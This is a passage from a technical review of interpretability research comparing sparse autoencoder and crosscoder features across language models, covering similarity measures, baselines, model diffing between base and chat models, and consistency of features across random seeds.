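Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance $\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$ between every pair of latents in model A, does the same in model B, and correlates the rankings of the two lists. Suppose the distances in model A are 0.4 between "king" and "queen", 1.2 between "queen" and "banana", and 1.3 between "king" and "banana". In model B they are 0.5, 1.4 and 1.2. The closest pair is the same in both models, but the other two pairs swap ranks, so the rank correlation is 0.5. RSA is stricter than SVCCA because SVCCA allows linear maps, which can stretch a space and change its distances.

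For a baseline, Lan and colleagues kept the same latents but paired them at random. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 for the matched pairs and 0.009 for random ones, while RSA was 0.195 for the matched pairs and 0.0004 for random ones. They used only 10 random pairings for the Gemma models, so the permutation formula can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 100 random pairings gave p-values of at most 0.01 for almost every combination of layers that didn't involve the first layer. Combinations with the first layer never showed significant similarity.

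They also tested groups of latents whose top tokens belonged to one topic, using 1,000 random pairings within each group:

| Models and layers | Topic | Pairs | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m (3), Pythia-160m (5) | Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| | Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| | Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-1-2B (12), Gemma-2-2B (14) | Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
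| | Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| | Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The random scores are higher for small groups because SVCCA can fit a few rows more easily than many, so comparing the 0.83 for emotions directly with the 0.59 for time is misleading. RSA scores were again lower for most of the Pythia groups, at 0.10 for time and 0.46 for emotions.

Rejecting this null shows that pairing latents by their activity gives some information about how their directions are arranged, but it does not show how many latents have a counterpart. A good match in activity also does not guarantee a similar arrangement. Lan and colleagues mention pairs with an average activity correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs on a single model, where two latents can have identical activity and perpendicular decoder directions,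 or the reverse.

### How filtering affects the result

Filtering raised the scores considerably. In a check on two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it unchanged. For one combination of layers in the Pythia models, removing matched pairs that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

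The filtered score is therefore a biased estimate of how similar the whole dictionaries are. Filtering left 3,553 of 16,384 latents (22%) in the Gemma comparison in the table, and 4,796 of 32,768 (15%) in the Pythia comparison. But the removed latents aren't necessarily model-specific. Lan and colleagues suggest that a latent active on an exclamation mark may carry information about the preceding words, so two such latents can match in activity and still mean different things.

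Filtering can also bias the p-value, depending on the filter. Removing punctuation latents does little harm, because the real and random pairings then use the same remaining latents. Requiring a common keyword is a bigger problem, because every real pair has to share one, while a random pairing can match "pain" with "smile". If words with related meanings are arranged similarly in both models, the real pairs will score higher even if their activity carries no information beyond the keyword.

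A fairer baseline would shuffle partners only among latents with the same keyword. In the Pythia emotions group, each model had four latents with "pain" among their top tokens, so the test would measure whether the chosen pairing of these latents scores higher than the other possible pairings. Researchers could also choose the filters on one pair of models, apply them unchanged to another pair, and report the unfiltered score alongside the filtered one.

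Removing matched pairs that share a latent creates a different bias. If features are continuous, one model's SAE may use one latent to cover a stretch of a manifold that the other model's SAE covers with three. The filter discards such cases and keeps the latents that look most like separate units, so the remaining pairs can't be used as evidence against the null hypothesis that features are continuous.

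### Transformers and Mamba models

Models with the same architecture might have matching features because of that architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a Transformer, Pythia-160M, with a state space model, Mamba-130M. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly, whereas Mamba carries forward a fixed-size summary. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer.

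Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. Over a million tokens, they found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba. Their baseline was a random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity as the Mamba SAE. They also measured two ceilings, one by comparing Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and the other by training a second set of SAEs on the first Pythia. They repeated the comparisons with models of 2.8 billion parameters:

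| Comparison | Mean best correlation, small models | Mean best correlation, 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and a random SAE | below 0.196 | – |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Pythia and a second Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |

If we take 0.196 as the floor and 0.806 as the ceiling, the small Pythia and Mamba models show

$$\frac{0.681 - 0.196}{0.806 - 0.196} \approx 0.80$$

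of the above-chance agreement that the method finds within one model. This is strong evidence against the view that SAE latents match only because the search is large or because sparse activity is easy to match. It also suggests that the architecture matters little, since a second Pythia does only slightly better. That comparison is a little generous to Mamba, which has twice as many layers and therefore offers twice as many candidates.

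Correlations for individual latents varied widely around the average. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and over 55% had one above 0.7. From Mamba to Pythia, the average rose to 0.74, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple latents. The results were less even for RWKV, a third architecture that combines elements of Transformers and recurrent networks. The average was 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV but only 0.49 in reverse.

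Neurons again matched less well than latents. The neurons' average best correlation was 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078, and fewer than 15% of them exceeded 0.4. This fits the explanation that comparing individual neurons misses shared features because of superposition.

Most latents with near-perfect partners were simple, active on a single word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate latents for complexity, the more complex ones had lower correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. A latent in one model may also correspond to several in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues give a simple model of this splitting, in which four latents that equally share the activity of one each have a co-activation with it of only 0.5. Scores would fall in much the same way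 if two SAEs divided a continuum in different places, so intermediate correlations are weak evidence of whether a feature is model-specific or continuous.

Wang and colleagues repeated the random baseline 16 times to estimate its spread, but their main experiment compared only one Pythia model with one Mamba model.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compares latents from Mamba-130m and the smaller Pythia-70m over 10 million tokens. It measures the similarity of two latents with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's latents lie towards the upper end of the observed range and calls this preliminary support for universality.

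A position within the observed range doesn't show how far the scores exceed chance, because the chance level depends on how often latents are active. The expected index for two unrelated latents is about 0.33 if each is active on half of all tokens, but about 0.005 if each is active on 1%. The figure also seems to conflict with another of Nagaraj's findings, that Mamba has "junk drawer" units combining unrelated formatting quirks that Pythia represents separately. Such units shouldn't have close one-to-one counterparts.

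*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps the activations of four models into a shared space and trains one SAE there, so no features need to be matched. The SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. On the same input, the active sets of any two models had a Jaccard index of about 0.6, meaning they shared about 24 of the 32 latents. Random sets would almost never share any. The index was just as high for OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE. But the mapping had already aligned the models before the SAE divided up their activations. The result shows that a common dictionary can describe all of them, though each model could still have features of its own that another dictionary would reveal.

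Vision research offers a better design for comparing separate dictionaries. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) matches units one-to-one, using the best overall assignment, and subtracts a chance score obtained by permutation. Matching each unit to its best partner independently inflated the scores by only 0.012 on average. The inflation could be larger for SAEs, where each latent has many thousands of candidate matches and near-duplicates are common.

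### Do latents match only because they respond to the same token?

Many SAE latents depend heavily on the current token. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activated 76% of the latents in one SAE on a model's eighth layer. If two models each have a latent for the token "bank", they do share a feature, but this match is weak evidence that they learned the same concepts.

None of the main baselines accounts for such matches. Random mixtures of neurons and random SAEs rarely contain clean detectors for single tokens, and random pairing joins latents for different words. Lan and colleagues came closer to a suitable baseline by comparing SAEs on a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs on a copy whose weights were random except for the token embeddings. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. However, they trained these SAEs on far less text than in their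 main experiments, and with the same limited training, only 2–4% of pairs survived even between ordinary models. Comparing two untrained models would also be more direct, since it would show how much agreement the text produces when neither model has learned anything.

Another approach is to predict each latent's activity from the token alone. Let $\bar h_j(t)$ be the average activity of latent $j$ on token $t$, estimated on separate text. The remaining activity and the share of variance that the token explains are

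$$r_j = h_j - \bar h_j(t), \qquad R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{E[r_j^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(h_j)}$$

Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons with a similar measure, dividing tokens by whether they had a given property. To control for tokens in a matching test, a researcher would correlate $r_j$ in one model with $r_k$ in the other.

Suppose "bank" makes up 1% of all tokens. A latent in model A is active on the half of its occurrences that concern money, and a latent in model B on the half that come early in a sentence. If these properties are independent, both latents are active on 0.25% of tokens, and their correlation is

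$$\frac{0.0025 - 0.005^2}{0.005 \times 0.995} \approx 0.50$$

This is far above Wang and colleagues' random baseline, although the latents share only the word. The correlation between $r_j$ and $r_k$ is zero. If both latents were active on every "bank" and nothing else, no activity would remain to compare, and the researcher should count the pair separately as a token match.

A permutation test can use the same idea by shuffling model B's activations among occurrences of the same token, rather than shuffling whole documents. For example, a shuffle might swap the activations at two occurrences of "bank". The researcher repeats the search for the best partner after each shuffle. The shuffled scores then include all the agreement that comes from the token, so only a shared response to context can raise the real score above them.

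The control could also cover the previous token or position in the text, since Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for both. But the text so far completely determines each model's activations, so controlling for all of it would leave nothing to match. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which properties of the text are too trivial to count.

In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) instead propose removing the shared vocabulary. They plan to take models trained separately on different languages, give them translations of the same sentences, and match their SAE latents one to one. A latent for the English word "bank" could then match a latent in a Japanese model only through something like its meaning.

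One baseline that Zhou and Salhan propose shuffles the order of the second model's latents before matching, but the best assignment doesn't depend on their order, so the score would be the same as without shuffling. Shuffling the sentences does give a valid baseline, because it breaks the link between translations. Zhou and Salhan also expect many of the shared latents to represent punctuation and numerals, which often look the same in different languages. The test would be more informative if they analysed those latents separately from the rest.

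## Features reported in only one of two models

Unmatched latents are weak evidence of model-specific features. A more direct approach is to train one dictionary on both models and look for latents that help reconstruct only one of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024), a note on preliminary work, introduced such a dictionary, called a crosscoder.

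### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder takes the activations of models A and B on the same text and computes one value $f_j$ for each latent $j$. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. Leaving out biases, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B$$

The original version minimises

$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \right)$$

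The last term is an L1 penalty on the lengths of both directions. If a latent is useful for only one model, training can lower the loss by shrinking its direction in the other model to zero. Researchers therefore look for exclusive latents by comparing the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert - \lVert d_j^B \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A \rVert, \lVert d_j^B \rVert)}\right)$$

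This relative norm is 1 if the latent adds nothing to model B's reconstruction, 0 if it adds nothing to model A's, and 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long. Lengths of 2 in model A and 0.5 in model B give 0.875.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, which Google made by training the base model further on conversations. Of their crosscoder's 73,728 latents, 3,176 had a relative norm of at least 0.9 with the chat model as model A, so they looked exclusive to the chat model. Another 1,437 looked exclusive to the base model, and 53,569 looked shared. A histogram of the relative norm had three clear peaks, which suggested three distinct kinds of latent. But most of the "chat-only" latents were false exclusives, meaning that the base model's activations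 contained them too.

### How the penalty creates false exclusives

Complete shrinkage can make a feature shared by both models appear in only one. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's. If the latent's value is 1, a base direction of length $d$ contributes $(0.3 - d)^2 + \lambda d$ to the loss, which is lowest at $d = 0.3 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the best base length is zero, while the chat direction shrinks only from 2 to 1.7. The relative norm is therefore 1, even though both models represent the concept.

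The other cause is latent decoupling, in which a chat-only latent represents a concept that other latents reconstruct in the base model. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with a value of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $2(1 + 1)\lambda = 4\lambda$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a value of 2, reconstruct the same activations with a total penalty of $2(1 + 0)\lambda + 2(0 + 1)\lambda = 4\lambda$, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind, in which the chat direction of a chat-only latent and the base direction of a base-only latent had a cosine above 0.9. In 60% of them, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the models use the same direction.

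To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a chat-only latent's direction and find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations over many texts $i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_i^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(i)\, (d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x_i^{\text{base}})}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(i)^2}$$

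They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the simple case of a latent that is either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model always represents the concept at half strength, or at full strength half the time.

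The same calculation can identify the cause. In complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. In latent decoupling, other latents supply the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction.

### How many exclusive latents survived

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which limits how many latents are active and puts no penalty on the lengths of their directions. This removes the direct pressure towards complete shrinkage. It also discourages latent decoupling, because a pair of exclusive latents takes up two places where one shared latent would do. They compared the two methods on five pairs of models, counting an exclusive as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

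| Model and further training | L1 exclusives | False | BatchTopK exclusives | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, more reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

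The number of Gemma latents that passed the filter, 133, depends on the cut-off, so it is not a count of the model's chat-specific features. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, 301 had error and reconstruction ratios below 0.2, 979 had both below 0.4, and 2,035 had both below 0.6. Latents are therefore specific to the chat model to varying degrees, and the L1 penalty produced the three clear peaks. This gradual difference between the two models does not show whether the features within either model are continuous.

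BatchTopK may also miss features that really are exclusive to one model. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it can displace an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents, they found more chat-only latents but also more latent decoupling.

The surviving latents affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added sets of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions diverged from the chat model's. They split the 3,176 top BatchTopK latents into halves by relative norm. Near the start of a response, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, a high relative norm did not identify the more effective latents, but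 latent scaling did. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured, so it may have missed some chat-specific features.

One surviving latent is active on requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers raised its value and asked the chat model a question about making cheese, the model began its answer with a refusal. About 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

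A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two share axes and most of their features. Latent scaling relies on this to test for a chat direction in the base activations. The results have little bearing on the correspondence null, which concerns separately trained models. They show that further training can add features or change when existing ones are active, but Minder and colleagues could not tell which had happened.

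### Crosscoders on separately trained models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common.

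That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfectly shared feature can have perpendicular directions in models with different axes. The same problem affects their remedy, which forces a chosen set of latents to have identical directions in both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues originally used this remedy to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They had found that exclusive latents tended to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings, so they reserved some latents for shared features to reduce the competition for space.

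With this change, Chaudhari and colleagues counted 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. They used looser cut-offs than Minder and colleagues (0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0.9), and their histogram did not divide clearly into three groups. They relied on the relative norm alone, so the 4,136 exclusive latents are only candidates for features found in one model. The norm can also make a latent look shared when it is not. In crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, *fmxcoders* reports that direction lengths were spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers drove each latent.

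*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared larger models from different companies, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each. If one model had "1989" as a single token and the other had "198" and "9", they paired the activation for "1989" with the one for "9".

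Another change to the crosscoder reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model and shares the other 90%. A reserved latent can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. This design fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance, at about 6,550 per model, even if the two models are identical. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false exclusives.

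As a check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latents' directions. They then steered both models by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model wrote. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, and the least similar received an exclusivity score of 5.

Several politically themed latents received the top score. Raising the value of one in Qwen made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, and lowering it made them less so. One in Llama produced claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts each, these two latents had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. They also found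 a Communist Party latent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication.

The researchers repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with different seeds and different numbers of reserved latents:

| Latent's topic | Model | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Qwen | found | found | 3 of 3 |
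| American exceptionalism | Llama | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Qwen | – | found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Qwen | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | – | – | 1 of 3 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the reserved latents do not capture meaningful differences. Both models' reserved sets contained latents for hacking, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation, which looks like latent decoupling. The top exclusivity score doesn't reliably filter out such cases. Other latents with that score concerned hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. The other model very likely represents at least some of these.

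The translation may partly explain this. The formula adds the map's constant term to every direction, but a direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel. Adding it shifts every translated direction the same way. In three of five published examples, on unrelated topics, the steered Qwen model repeated phrases about "the user". This would fit the explanation, although strong steering often produces repetition anyway.

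### Testing a claim of exclusivity

To show that model B lacks a feature of model A, a researcher should first try to predict the latent's activity from B's activations. The predictor can be as simple as

$$\hat{f}_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x^B + b)$$

fitted separately at each layer of B and tested on new text. A much more powerful predictor might work out the feature for itself from other information in the activations. The score also needs a floor, from predicting the latent from the current token alone, and a ceiling, from predicting it from A's own activations. Suppose the ceiling is 90% of the variance, and B's activations and the token alone each explain 30%. B's activations then do no better than the token. Rare latents require a lot of text, since a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 provides only ten examples per million tokens.

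The prediction test can also keep a continuum that both models share from being mistaken for a feature of only one. In the earlier example, two SAEs divide the same circle of hours at different places, so no latent of B matches A's latent for 8 to 16 o'clock. A straight line can still separate exactly that arc from the rest of B's circle, so the predictor can detect when A's latent is active.

If the prediction fails, the researcher should check that it still fails after retraining the dictionary with other seeds and sizes, since single latents often change between runs. The researcher should match latents across runs by their activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken grouped their latents by topic instead, and the descriptions of the Communist Party latent ranged from the persecution of Chinese activists to authoritarian governments in general.

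Finally, an intervention should have an effect in one model only, and the researcher has to know how often the same intervention fails for shared features. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate latents are exclusive to one model, and translation fails for 95% of those and 20% of the shared ones. It will then fail for about 48 exclusive latents and 190 shared ones, so only about a fifth of the failures involve exclusive latents. Searching model B's own activations for a direction that produces the same effect would also help, in case the translation missed it.

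Qwen's Communist Party latent comes closest to meeting these standards, because it returned in every run and steering with it had almost no effect in Llama. But steering doesn't show whether Llama's activations predict when the latent is active. They probably do, at least partly, since Llama can recognise and discuss the same topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction without a direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. The two models may share the feature and differ only in what they do when the topic comes up.

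## Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds

The agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model sets the ceiling for a test of the correspondence null, because differences between models can't cause the SAEs to disagree. The SAEs also use the same coordinate axes, so researchers can compare their decoder directions directly.

### How many latents return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their starting weights. Each SAE in their main pair used the TopK rule, had 32,768 latents, and reconstructed the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

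Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent *a* in one SAE has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents *c* and *d* in the other, while latent *b* has cosines of 0.85 and 0.2. Both *a* and *b* are closest to *c*. Pairing *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* gives a total of 1.1, while pairing *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* gives 1.65, so the algorithm returns the second pairing. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

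By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The overlap shrank with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one matches, gave almost the same result.

Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each SAE, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would have gone unmatched. So some latents appear reliably across seeds, while others hardly ever reappear.

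Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description was 87% accurate at predicting which texts activated it. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE was active on single characters inside longer, often non-English, words.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Because they share a seed, these SAEs may agree with one another more than independently trained SAEs would.

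### Why other studies report higher figures

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart. Their criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, requiring only a decoder cosine above 0.7 with any latent in the other SAE. Their SAEs were also smaller than most of Paulo and Belrose's and used an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when they tried L1 penalties on GPT-2.

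Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between seeds as a standard measure of an SAE's quality, because nobody can replicate a finding about a latent that disappears on retraining. They measure it with the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the $n$ decoder directions $a_i$ and $a'_i$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

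TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M had a mean cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired latents. The mean would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but also if three quarters had 0.95 and the rest 0.35, so a score of 0.80 doesn't imply that 80% of latents matched.

The choice of measure explains only part of the gap. In one comparison of two runs, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so these SAEs do seem more alike than those of Paulo and Belrose, which had twice as many latents and reconstructed a different part of the model. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so a researcher who tunes an SAE for reconstruction should expect lower consistency.

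Latents that were active more often were more consistent across seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most common. This may explain why Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average.

A high score can also result from autoencoders learning fewer features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents found in all their seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one configuration, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

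### What changes with dictionary size

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues added each latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents separately to an SAE with 768, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They call this procedure stitching. Latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Latents above 0.7 usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE added the same information twice.

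Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) fell below the threshold. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. If the two SAEs had come from different models, a researcher might have concluded that 43% of the larger SAE's latents were model-specific.

Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and several other topics. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini identified the latent from five options 73% of the time. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these combinations miss much of what distinguishes the larger SAE's latents.

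Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. That would make it hard to catalogue a model with one SAE, but it is weak evidence for the continuity null, because an SAE of the wrong size also gives unstable results when the true features are discrete. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data made from 80 known directions. SAEs with 160 latents recovered those directions well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but scored 0.77 when compared with each other. With twice as many latents as features, each run could learn a different set of good matches. When the data had 800 true features and the SAEs had 80 latents, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

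Song and colleagues also prove that the dictionary is unique if every reconstruction is exact, each input uses at most $k$ latents and the data contain a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents. Their smallest experiment has 16 latents and $k$ = 3, so the set would need 940,800 examples. SAEs in that experiment came close to recovering the true directions from only 50,000, so the proof requires more data than is necessary. The assumption of exact reconstruction is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to language models, because SAEs trained on them always leave some error.

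### What cosine would chance produce?

A cosine threshold of 0.7 may sound lenient, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions almost never reach it. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. For a latent with 16,384 candidate partners, the best cosine is at most about

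$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

This formula slightly overestimates the typical value, which is nearer 0.14. The best of all 268 million pairs between two such dictionaries would typically reach only about 0.21, so random directions can't explain any appreciable number of matches above 0.7.

But random directions are too easy a baseline, because they are spread evenly over the whole space. SAEs are trained to reconstruct a model's activations, so they concentrate their latents in the directions along which those activations vary most. If all 16,384 directions lay in the same 50 dimensions, the best cosine for a latent would typically be about 0.5. In 20 dimensions it would be about 0.75, and most latents would match by chance. The results of Paulo and Belrose suggest that the true chance level is above 0.14, because latents with no clear counterpart, whose encoder and decoder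 pairings gave different partners, still had an average cosine of 0.33.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a somewhat stricter baseline. They randomly rotated one SAE's whole dictionary, which preserves any clusters among its latents, and no pair reached 0.7. However, rotation also moves the clusters away from the directions in which the activations vary most. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a better control by training SAEs on Gaussian noise with the covariance of real activations. This keeps the variances and correlations the same for both SAEs but removes the rest of the structure. Other baselines use SAEs with frozen parts or SAEs trained on untrained models.

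### Reappearance probability

An overall match rate hides the large differences between latents. To measure them, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated how often each of its latents reappeared in the other 95:

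$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE $k$, and the bracketed term is 1 when a match exists and 0 otherwise.

The average $\hat{p}$ was about 0.75, so a second SAE typically matched about three quarters of the anchor's latents. The distribution had a tall peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of latents were stable, with $\hat{p}$ of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with $\hat{p}$ of at most 0.05. The remaining 38% were in between. Sampling error doesn't account for all of these intermediate values, since the standard error with 95 comparisons is at most about 0.05.

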